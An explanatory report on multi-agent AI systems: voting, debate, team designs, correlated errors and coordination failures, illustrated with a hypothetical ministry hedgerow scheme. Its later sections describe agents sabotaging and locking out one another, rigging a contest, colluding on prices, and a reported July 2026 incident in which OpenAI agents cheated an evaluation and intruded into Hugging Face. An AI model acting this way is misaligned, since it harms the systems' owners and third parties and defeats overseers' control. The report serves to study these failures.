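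Pooling cannot explain the rise from −20.03 to −0.26, because Metaculus pooled the bots' forecasts in both years. Either the bots improved or the questions suited them better. Pooling did seem to help a little within a tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, although the differences among these small teams were mostly noise. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The reason may be that weak bots can add more error than useful disagreement, which is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem.

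Strong models may disagree too little for pooling their forecasts to help much. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches and graded them by the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. Individual models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and averaging all seven forecasts beat the models' mean score by only 0.0047. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models' forecasts scored 0.219, worse than both the best of the four (0.217) and the price (0.176) on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

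In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions that had already been settled. The average correlation was 0.77, which by the formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

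The 0.77 figure overstates how much the models share faults. If three perfect forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, all three have the same error, even though none made a mistake. The models were also older and had to answer from memory, and they might differ more if they could look for their own evidence. Still, consulting three companies' models in this way is far from getting three independent opinions.

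### What different models, prompts and information can do

Each agent's error consists of a part it shares with the other agents and a part of its own. Averaging many agents' judgements removes nearly all of the individual error but leaves the shared error unchanged. To make a large swarm more accurate, its designers therefore have to reduce the shared error.

A lower correlation does not prove they have succeeded. Suppose the shared part and the agent's own part each have a variance of 1, so the correlation is 0.5. If a designer makes the agents answer more randomly and the variance of their own part rises to 3, the correlation falls to 0.25, and the effective number of 100 agents rises from about 2 to 3.9. But each agent is a worse judge, and the variance of their average has risen slightly, from 1.01 to 1.03. The ministry should compare the swarm's accuracy before and after, rather than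 rely on the effective number.

Changing the prompt appears to do little for accuracy. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible labels and made the models' answers more random, but the panel's effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes did not help much either, as the stable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation.

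Prompts can increase variety more. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the responses they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good. Prompts like these might help a ministry find unusual hedgerow schemes, but they would not make nine agents independent judges of whether a scheme works.

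Using different models reduces the correlation between their judgements, though less than you would expect from their different brands. In the study of rough estimates, switching from one model to several cut the correlation from 0.91 to 0.59. In Kohli's panel, however, models from different families were about as correlated as models from the same family, and keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also finds that mixing families barely reduces shared error.

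Aitchison and colleagues give the best evidence that choosing the right models can help. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 Metaculus questions. The winning team took two forecasts from a model with extra training in forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third-best forecaster by itself, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The researchers chose and scored the winning team on the same questions, which inflates the result, and they work for Mantic, a forecasting company. A ministry could still copy their method by measuring which models' errors differ on past cases and paying for those models.

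Agents with different information should differ more than agents with different instructions. If one reads farm accounts, another satellite images and a third the surveys from earlier schemes, an out-of-date farm count will mislead only the first. Research on forecasting offers some support for this. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than a prediction market, but combining the two did better than the market alone, so the system must have contributed something the market price lacked. In *ForecastGym*, by contrast, no blend of models and market beat the market alone. Agents with different information can also still share some errors. If all three believe that farmers respond to payments more readily than they do, each will interpret its own evidence to fit that belief.

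Private information is another problem for voting. Suppose one of nine agents finds from tenancy records that a third of the farmers would need a landlord's consent to plant hedgerows. The other eight don't have this information and vote to adopt the scheme. The one agent is outvoted eight to one, unless it can tell the others, or the official, why it disagrees.

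## Do teams of AI agents outperform a single agent?

A vote uses only the agents' final answers. Agents can also work as a team, by dividing up a task or discussing it, and some teams have beaten single agents by wide margins. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a team in which its model Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index. The team split up the work and found them, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

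Anthropic said that teams of agents work mainly because they help use enough tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes and that customers pay for. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the company's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A team that does better because it uses more tokens may still be useful, but its result does not show that teamwork helped.

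### Why both sides need the same budget

If five agents debate the hedgerow scheme's budget for three rounds, they call a language model 15 times, while a single answer takes one call. They also use more tokens rereading one another's messages. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran debates of this size and found that each cost about as much as 22 separate answers. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote among 22 separate answers, which the ministry could have bought for about the same price.

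Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. Across 474 comparisons with a vote or with an alternative on a matched budget, teams did no better in 74% of cases and were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat a vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures do not measure how often teams fail in general. The average gap was only 1.2 points in the comparisons that deliberately limited both sides to the same amount of some resource.

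One of the nine, Tran and Kiela's (2026) *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. It compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, such as which river runs through the town where a film's director was born. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000, they were nearly level, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams clearly outperformed the single agent only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning.

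Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises. An agent that made perfect use of everything it read would therefore do at least as well as one that read only other agents' summaries of the same material.

Real models do not make perfect use of what they read, so a team can sometimes outperform a single agent. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in stages did better than the single agent. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent still did better. The irrelevant material in a ministry's ordinary documents may therefore not be enough to justify using a team.

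No comparison can hold everything equal. Even with the same number of tokens, agents working in parallel may finish sooner than a single agent, and an official who needs the hedgerow analysis by noon may reasonably pay for that speed.

### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues, whose classification of team designs appears above, ran a much broader comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Besides the independent, orchestrated and decentralised designs, they tried a hybrid, in which specialists under an orchestrator could also exchange some messages directly. Every design had the same instructions and tools. Agents in a team got fewer steps each, so that the team's total matched the single agent's. Two designs had these average success rates:

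| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than the single agent on web tasks (35%) and office tasks (66%). The average effect of using a team was −0.3% across all tasks and designs, but effects ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline.

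The financial questions divided naturally into separate tasks. One agent could look into news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and tended not to search widely enough.

In Minecraft crafting, by contrast, a single agent did better than a team. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

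The hedgerow analysis contains both kinds of work. Separate agents can study earlier schemes and look for vague wording in the draft. But the payment rate affects how many farmers join, which affects the total cost, which affects what rate the ministry can afford. A team that split these steps among different agents would probably do worse than one agent that worked through them all.

Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This was their most statistically robust finding, but it is still only a rule of thumb. Decentralised teams did better than the single agent on office tasks, where it succeeded 63% of the time, and orchestrated teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time. The researchers' full formula picked the best design for 87% of the cases held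 back to test it, but it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on new kinds of task.

If the turning point is real, better models will make teams unnecessary for some tasks that now benefit from them. The models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already well behind the best available. The exact percentages are therefore probably more out of date than the contrast between work that can be divided and work that can't.

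The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Orchestrated teams and single agents had almost the same overall success rate (46.3% and 46.6%), but the single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, so the matching must have left some of their tokens out. Any resulting bias would have favoured the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains a little less so.

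### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used records of each run to estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, independent agents scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrids 5.1 and orchestrated teams 4.4. Independent agents never see each other's mistakes, but nobody else checks their work either, so every mistake goes into the combined answer. In a decentralised team, other agents can challenge a mistake during discussion. An orchestrator can catch it before using the specialist's report.

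Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, but about 1.2 times as many. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they worked, the spread of errors did not help predict performance.

The setups also differed in the kinds of errors they made. Orchestrated teams failed to use information they had already established 8% of the time, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents, presumably because the orchestrator brought the pieces together. Hybrids had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, because their agents had more ways to communicate and therefore more chances to misunderstand each other. Their rate was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for orchestrated teams.

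### What larger teams cost

Coordination gets more expensive as a team grows. A single agent in Kim and colleagues' study took 7.2 turns per task on average, an orchestrated team 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. The researchers fitted a curve to these averages:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

*n* is the number of agents. Because the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the team more than doubles the turns. The curve gives about 157 turns for ten agents, though it is extrapolated from much smaller teams. With a fixed budget, that many turns leave each agent little for its own reasoning. When the researchers tried teams of up to nine, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents, while a stronger one did best with fewer in decentralised teams.

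*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose as agents used more tokens to coordinate. This measures efficiency, not the quality of the applications, and total token use rose throughout. Neither study supports a universal limit of seven or eight agents, because a task that splits into a thousand separate searches needs far less coordination than building a web application.

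### 266 bugs against 21

Searching software for security flaws is one such task, since agents can examine different code at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular sections of the code and had them work without communicating.

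With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about thirteen times as many flaws in total, but about three times as many per token, since it used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the separate agents used about 310,000.

The two groups also searched different code. Anthropic had told the separate agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the coordinated agents could look anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside the core. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core. Even if we count all 27 million of the coordinated agents' tokens toward the roughly 133 flaws they found in the core, they used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. This is still lower than the separate agents' 310,000, but the separate agents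 found only 21 flaws, too few to make much of the difference.

The coordinated agents may therefore have done better mainly because they could choose where to look. But they also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which the forum may have helped them do. To find out whether the forum helped, Anthropic would need to give 45 agents the same freedom without one. The model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinated group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

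Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. A software maintainer who can afford both methods should consider using both. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually outperform separate ones, but this experiment does not show that they already do.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In this design, agents read one another's answers, revise their own, and then usually vote.

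In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debate by also taking a vote on the agents' initial answers, before any debate. They ran five agents on seven sets of questions. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% correct, the best form of debate 73.8% and the initial vote 76.9%. With another, Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Every debate begins with those same initial answers, so the ministry would have paid extra for the discussion and got a worse result.

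Longer debates tended to reduce accuracy more. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents' initial vote was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, they were right only 67% of the time.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. An agent's belief is like a bag of ten balls, seven marked with the right answer and three with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 70% of the time. In a debate, it sees the answers of five such agents and adds a matching ball for each. On average, 3.5 of the new balls are right, which makes 10.5 out of 15, or 70% again. A debate can improve or worsen the agent's belief, but the average change is zero, a property that makes the process a martingale. By contrast, a majority vote among five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, is right 84% of the time.

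This model leaves out the possibility that agents recognise a good argument when they see one, which is what people hope for from a debate. To show how much this could help, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. They could do this only because they knew the answers, but a verifier might play the same role on some tasks. A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer without trusting whoever produced it, such as a program that checks proofs. No such program exists for judging whether a hedgerow scheme is worth adopting.

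Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Experiments have to decide which theory fits real agents better, and most of them show little or no benefit from debate:

- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three small-model agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers. The vote did as well on mathematics and general knowledge, and 2.3 points better on common-sense questions. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.
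- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had some agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. On hard exam questions, they did at least as well as agents that debated, so the benefit came from having a second look.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.
- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a workshop study in which debate came out 1.3 points ahead at equal computing cost, which was within the margin of uncertainty.

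Teams may do better when their agents differ. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat voting on medical questions, 84% to 82%.

In theory, discussion should help most when agents hold different information, as when only one agent had read the tenancy records. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving five agents some shared evidence that favoured a wrong option, plus private evidence that together pointed to the right one. Debate led to the right answer 18% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote that used about as much compute. Guessing among the four options would have got 25%, and one agent with all the evidence got 92.5%. The model was small, and Anthropic reports that groups of its much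 stronger Mythos 5 got about 85% on a similar task, though a single agent with all the facts did better there too. If the tenancy records fit into one agent's context along with everything else, the ministry should put them there.

### When a team is worth its cost

A team is worth using when its extra successes are worth more than its extra cost:

(team's success rate − alternative's success rate) × value of a success > team's cost − alternative's cost

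A team of agents should be compared with the best option that doesn't use a team, such as one agent that thinks for longer, a vote among separate answers or a stronger model. In the workshop study cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, agents running on a small model did worse than a single answer from a model about nine times the size, no matter how the researchers organised the agents.

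Suppose the ministry's financial questions resemble those in Kim and colleagues' study, where an orchestrated team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. If one agent costs £2 per question and the team £6, the extra £4 raises the success rate by 28 percentage points, so the team pays for itself if a correct answer is worth more than about £14. If the official also needs an extra half hour to check the team's work, at £40 an hour, the threshold rises to about £86, so checking may well cost more than the tokens.

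The ministry can estimate the success rates of a team and a single agent by running both on past cases. A team is most worth trying when the work splits into largely independent parts, a single agent often fails, and someone can check the combined result. For step-by-step work, one agent is the better default. When several agents have the same information and the question has a definite answer, the ministry should start with a vote and add debate only if it is shown to improve the results.

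Passing this test shows that a team performs well, but nobody in these experiments used a team's answers to make a decision. The 63% success rate in financial analysis measures only the agents' performance. Such agents could help an analyst judge better, or they could lead an employer to stop consulting the analyst. In the bug-finding experiment, an AI agent decided which flaws were valid. A maintainer who receives 266 reports instead of 21 has far more to assess in the same working day.

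Two teams with the same accuracy can also differ in how much they help the person they advise. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests on exam questions, debate was about as accurate as a vote on a similar budget. But all five debating agents agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately. An official who treats disagreement as a reason to look more closely would get that warning less often from agents that had debated.

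## How do groups of agents fail when each member seems to work?

A group can fail even when each agent in it does its own job correctly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated driving. One language model was trained on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations because they had learned incompatible rules. General-purpose models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

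Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents share a goal but their actions do not fit together. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach one result when another possible result would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when sellers fix prices.

Distinguishing between miscoordination, conflict and collusion matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. Better communication helps agents that share a goal, but it also helps sellers fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

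### Where ordinary teamwork breaks down

Suppose the hedgerow swarm's cost specialist reports that the scheme will cost £12 million a year. The orchestrator mistakes this for the five-year total. The reviewing agent finds the £12 million figure in the specialist's report and approves the analysis. The specialist's estimate was right, and the reviewer did the check it was told to do, but the official reads that a £60 million scheme will cost £12 million.

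Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for failures in records from seven systems that run teams of agents. Human experts helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model used the list to label 1,642 records. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as when agents departed from the task's requirements or repeated finished steps. About 32% arose between agents, such as when one ignored another's input or guessed instead of asking for clarification. The other 24% or so were failures to check the work properly.

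A single agent can also repeat itself or misread its instructions, so not all of these failures come from working in a group. Weak models don't explain all of them either, since Cemri and colleagues improved some teams' results by redesigning the team while keeping the same model.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, uses the three categories to identify places where someone could check a team's work. These are the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the standard the finished work must meet. The hedgerow error happened at a handoff. A reviewer looking only for the number 12 would miss it, however many times it checked.

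Unchecked handoffs can also make weak evidence look strong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in sequence, each using the previous agent's output. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial, and the team produced a confident probability from very little evidence.

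Some of the 14 failures depend on how designers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their own private records. Three of the failures, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise there, but new ones do, such as a team failing to discover that a member has an ability the team needs. A ministry whose agents work with those of farmers' unions and conservation charities would face the new failures as well as some of the old ones.

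### What newer models have changed

Anthropic tested several generations of its models on work whose parts depend on one another. It told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game, which they worked on for 12 hours. The set-up resembled the bug-finding experiment, but the agents also shared a store of code.

Agents submitted changes for the group to merge into the main version of the game. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 changes and those on Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on both models merged a much smaller share of their changes in large groups than in small ones.

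Later models merged most of their changes, but not always because they were collaborating. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, each agent avoided conflicts by working mostly on files it had written itself. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. This supports Hammond and colleagues' prediction that miscoordination will decline.

Telling the agents how to organise themselves made little difference. Anthropic gave some groups prescribed roles, such as programming, art direction and testing. In others, it appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Every version of the game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace that did not suit human players. A manager who looked only at the share of merged changes would have missed these faults. Anthropic concluded that its models have poor taste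 in games and need a lot of human direction.

### How a group can miss an answer that its members have

Even without a misunderstanding, a group can choose the wrong option when its members together have the evidence for the right one. Psychologists who study this in people call it a hidden profile.

Suppose four agents have to recommend either five-year or twenty-year hedgerow contracts. All four know the same three points in favour of five years: the contracts cost less, involve simpler forms and are popular with farmers. Each agent also has one private finding in favour of twenty years. If all seven points matter equally, twenty years wins by four to three. The group can still choose five years, in the following way:

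1. Each agent sees three points for five years and one for twenty, so it reasonably prefers five.
2. The agents announce their preferences, and the unanimous result looks like strong support. But all four have relied on the same three points.
3. The discussion brings up shared points more often than private ones. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any point it knows, a shared point has a 76% chance of coming up, because four agents could mention it. A private finding has only a 30% chance.
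4. An agent would prefer twenty years only after hearing the private findings of all three colleagues, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. The group sees no reason to continue and recommends five years.

Each agent has weighed its evidence reasonably well, but the group errs by treating four opinions as four pieces of evidence and by ending the discussion before every agent has shared what only it knows.

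Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind with each of several models. In each discussion, four agents chose between two options in a decision such as hiring, investing or buying property. The Mythos 5 groups chose the better option 85% of the time, as mentioned above, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

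An agent that speaks up may still give in to criticism. In a second forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, some agents held a correct minority view but dropped it after their peers criticised it.

A ministry could ask each agent to list the evidence that only it has before any agent states a preference. It would be riskier to tell agents to believe any other agent that disagrees with them. Anthropic also tested how agents respond to a liar. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout lied, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

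Agents that trust a lone colleague more will do better with hidden profiles and worse with liars. Anthropic points out that people don't rely on a single level of trust. Courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and the risk to their reputation discourages people from lying. Agents have few equivalents of these safeguards, but Mythos 5 did better on both tests, which suggests that better models can reduce both problems at once.

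### Why large groups can split into camps

A group that fails to agree may be less dangerous than one that agrees on the wrong answer. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied both outcomes with a puzzle. They hid a country's flag, gave each agent a small piece of it and let the agents exchange guesses and reasons. A piece of plain red could come from any of dozens of flags, while an agent with a distinctive emblem might know the answer at once.

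In the main experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew one speaker and one listener at random from the group. Each agent remembered at most eight messages. When every agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and lower in larger ones.

Small groups reached a wrong consensus, defined as at least 85% of agents choosing the same wrong country, more often than large groups did. Large groups more often split, with at least a quarter of the agents supporting each of two countries. For example, when the hidden flag was France's, a group of 4 lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 divided between France and Peru.

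Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, says the camps form because agents can hear only their nearest neighbours. Pavlova, interviewed in the same piece, says that members of a large group mostly talk to those who already sound like them. But in the experiment, speakers came at random from the whole group. Although each agent heard only a few others at a time, it had no fixed neighbours and could not choose to hear like-minded agents.

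Pavlova and Tanaka's paper offers a better explanation, based on who holds which evidence. Some agents have a piece of evidence that settles the question in favour of the true country, while others have one that seems to settle it in favour of a rival. Agents of both kinds mostly keep their first opinion. The rest have ambiguous evidence and copy what they hear.

Suppose each agent has a 12% chance of a piece that points clearly to France and a 6% chance of one that seems to point clearly to Peru. The chance that a group contains at least one agent of each kind then depends on its size:

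| Agents in the group | At least one firm supporter of France | At least one firm supporter of Peru |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 22% |
| 16 | 87% | 63% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 98% |

A group of 4 often has no firm supporters of either country, so its members copy one another until they agree, possibly on the wrong answer. A group of 64 nearly always has firm supporters of both. Neither side can convert the other, and the undecided agents keep hearing from both. If the undecided agents copy without favouring either country, their opinions settle in proportion to each side's number of firm supporters. With these figures, about two-thirds of the group would support France and one-third Peru.

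This explains the camps better than it explains the fall in accuracy. In the model, if undecided agents copy without bias, the average share supporting the true country keeps rising with group size. Pavlova and Tanaka could reproduce the peak at a medium size only by assuming that undecided agents accept some answers more readily than others, and by using separate estimates of how misleading each flag's pieces were.

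Better evidence also had less effect in large groups. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a highly informative piece of evidence, accuracy improved by about 40% in groups of 8 but by only about 17% in groups of 128. A single agent that has read the tenancy records could similarly have little effect on a swarm of hundreds.

Whether agents benefited from considering each other's guesses depended on how they communicated. When every agent could see all the others' current guesses, stronger instructions to consider them raised the average share of agents supporting the correct country from 54% to 81%. When agents spoke only in random pairs, too much encouragement to rely on others lowered accuracy, because mistaken messages also spread. Teams that mixed GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.4, did better than teams of either model alone.

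Pavlova and Tanaka call the game a toy and warn against applying its results directly to working swarms. One important difference is that agents in the game could only describe their piece of the flag, while agents in a ministry can usually attach the tenancy records. The split into two camps is still of some use to an official, because it gives a reason to look at the evidence, which a wrong consensus does not. But an orchestrator that reports only the majority view would hide the split.

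### Agents with incompatible instructions

Conflict can start with a mistake by the people giving the instructions. Anthropic gave three agents access to the same computer, which ran software written in Python. It told each agent to rewrite the software in a different programming language and did not mention the other agents. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

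With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. None of the three assignments was harmful or called for sabotage.

The outcome of the conflicts depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many truces, with various models, agents apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked a person to intervene.

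The results for Mythos 5 are better than you would expect from the warning that more capable agents could make conflict worse. But in some runs, agents running on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked out their colleagues before restoring their access. Even a brief lockout could interrupt a service on a computer that people were relying on. Anthropic concluded that a model's ability to carry out tasks and its willingness to cooperate can improve separately.

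Agents that agree to a truce can also take a decision away from people. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the software performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set. The contest ended the conflict, but no person had decided that performance should matter most.

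The same could happen with policy. Suppose the ministry's finance team tells its agent to keep the hedgerow scheme under £50 million, and the wildlife team tells another to cover every county. If both goals can't be met, the minister should choose between them. An open conflict between the agents would at least make the disagreement obvious, but if they settled on 30 counties without reporting it, they would produce a tidy proposal that hid the choice from the minister.

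Agents with similar instructions can also come into conflict when they compete for something scarce. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. To get their jobs accepted, they began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests make sense for an agent acting alone, but when all the agents make them, almost none succeed.

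Agents running on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to react alike. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does, agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. So correlated errors can limit what a swarm gains from a vote and also make it more likely to break down suddenly.

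### Sellers that stop competing

Suppose the ministry asks three nurseries to supply hedge plants, and each nursery has an agent that sets its price. If each pays £10 for a bundle of plants and charges £15, they share the sales equally. A nursery that lowered its price to £14.90 could take all the sales and almost triple its profit. The others would have the same incentive, so competition should push the price down towards £10.

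Anthropic tested agents in this kind of market, which economists call Bertrand competition. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise their own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would reduce everyone's profits, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

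Even without private messages, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. Each agent served its own nursery well at the ministry's expense. This is harder for a regulator to detect because there are no messages to read. It also shows that separate owners with opposed interests do not ensure competition.

A ministry relies on similar opposition when it asks one agent to criticise another's work. If the critic learns that approving drafts saves everyone rounds of work, it could become lenient without agreeing to. The pricing experiment shows that cutting off private communication may not be enough to keep agents opposed to one another, though it did not test reviewers.

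### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

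These agents divided the labour, although nobody had told them to work together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents investigating weaknesses, others looking for credentials and others coordinating. Axios reports that one lead agent handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the rest.

Agents also adopted one another's goals. One paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group.

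A minority of the agents refused. Some left after deciding that the activity was unethical, one rejected a proposal to email an outsider, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports the investigators' estimate that 90% of the agents active on the board when the intrusion began took part.

OpenAI staff had early signs of trouble in late May, when one team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, and testing resumed.

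OpenAI also names safeguards that it used elsewhere but not in these tests, including the instructions and controls in its public products, automatic review of risky actions, and monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

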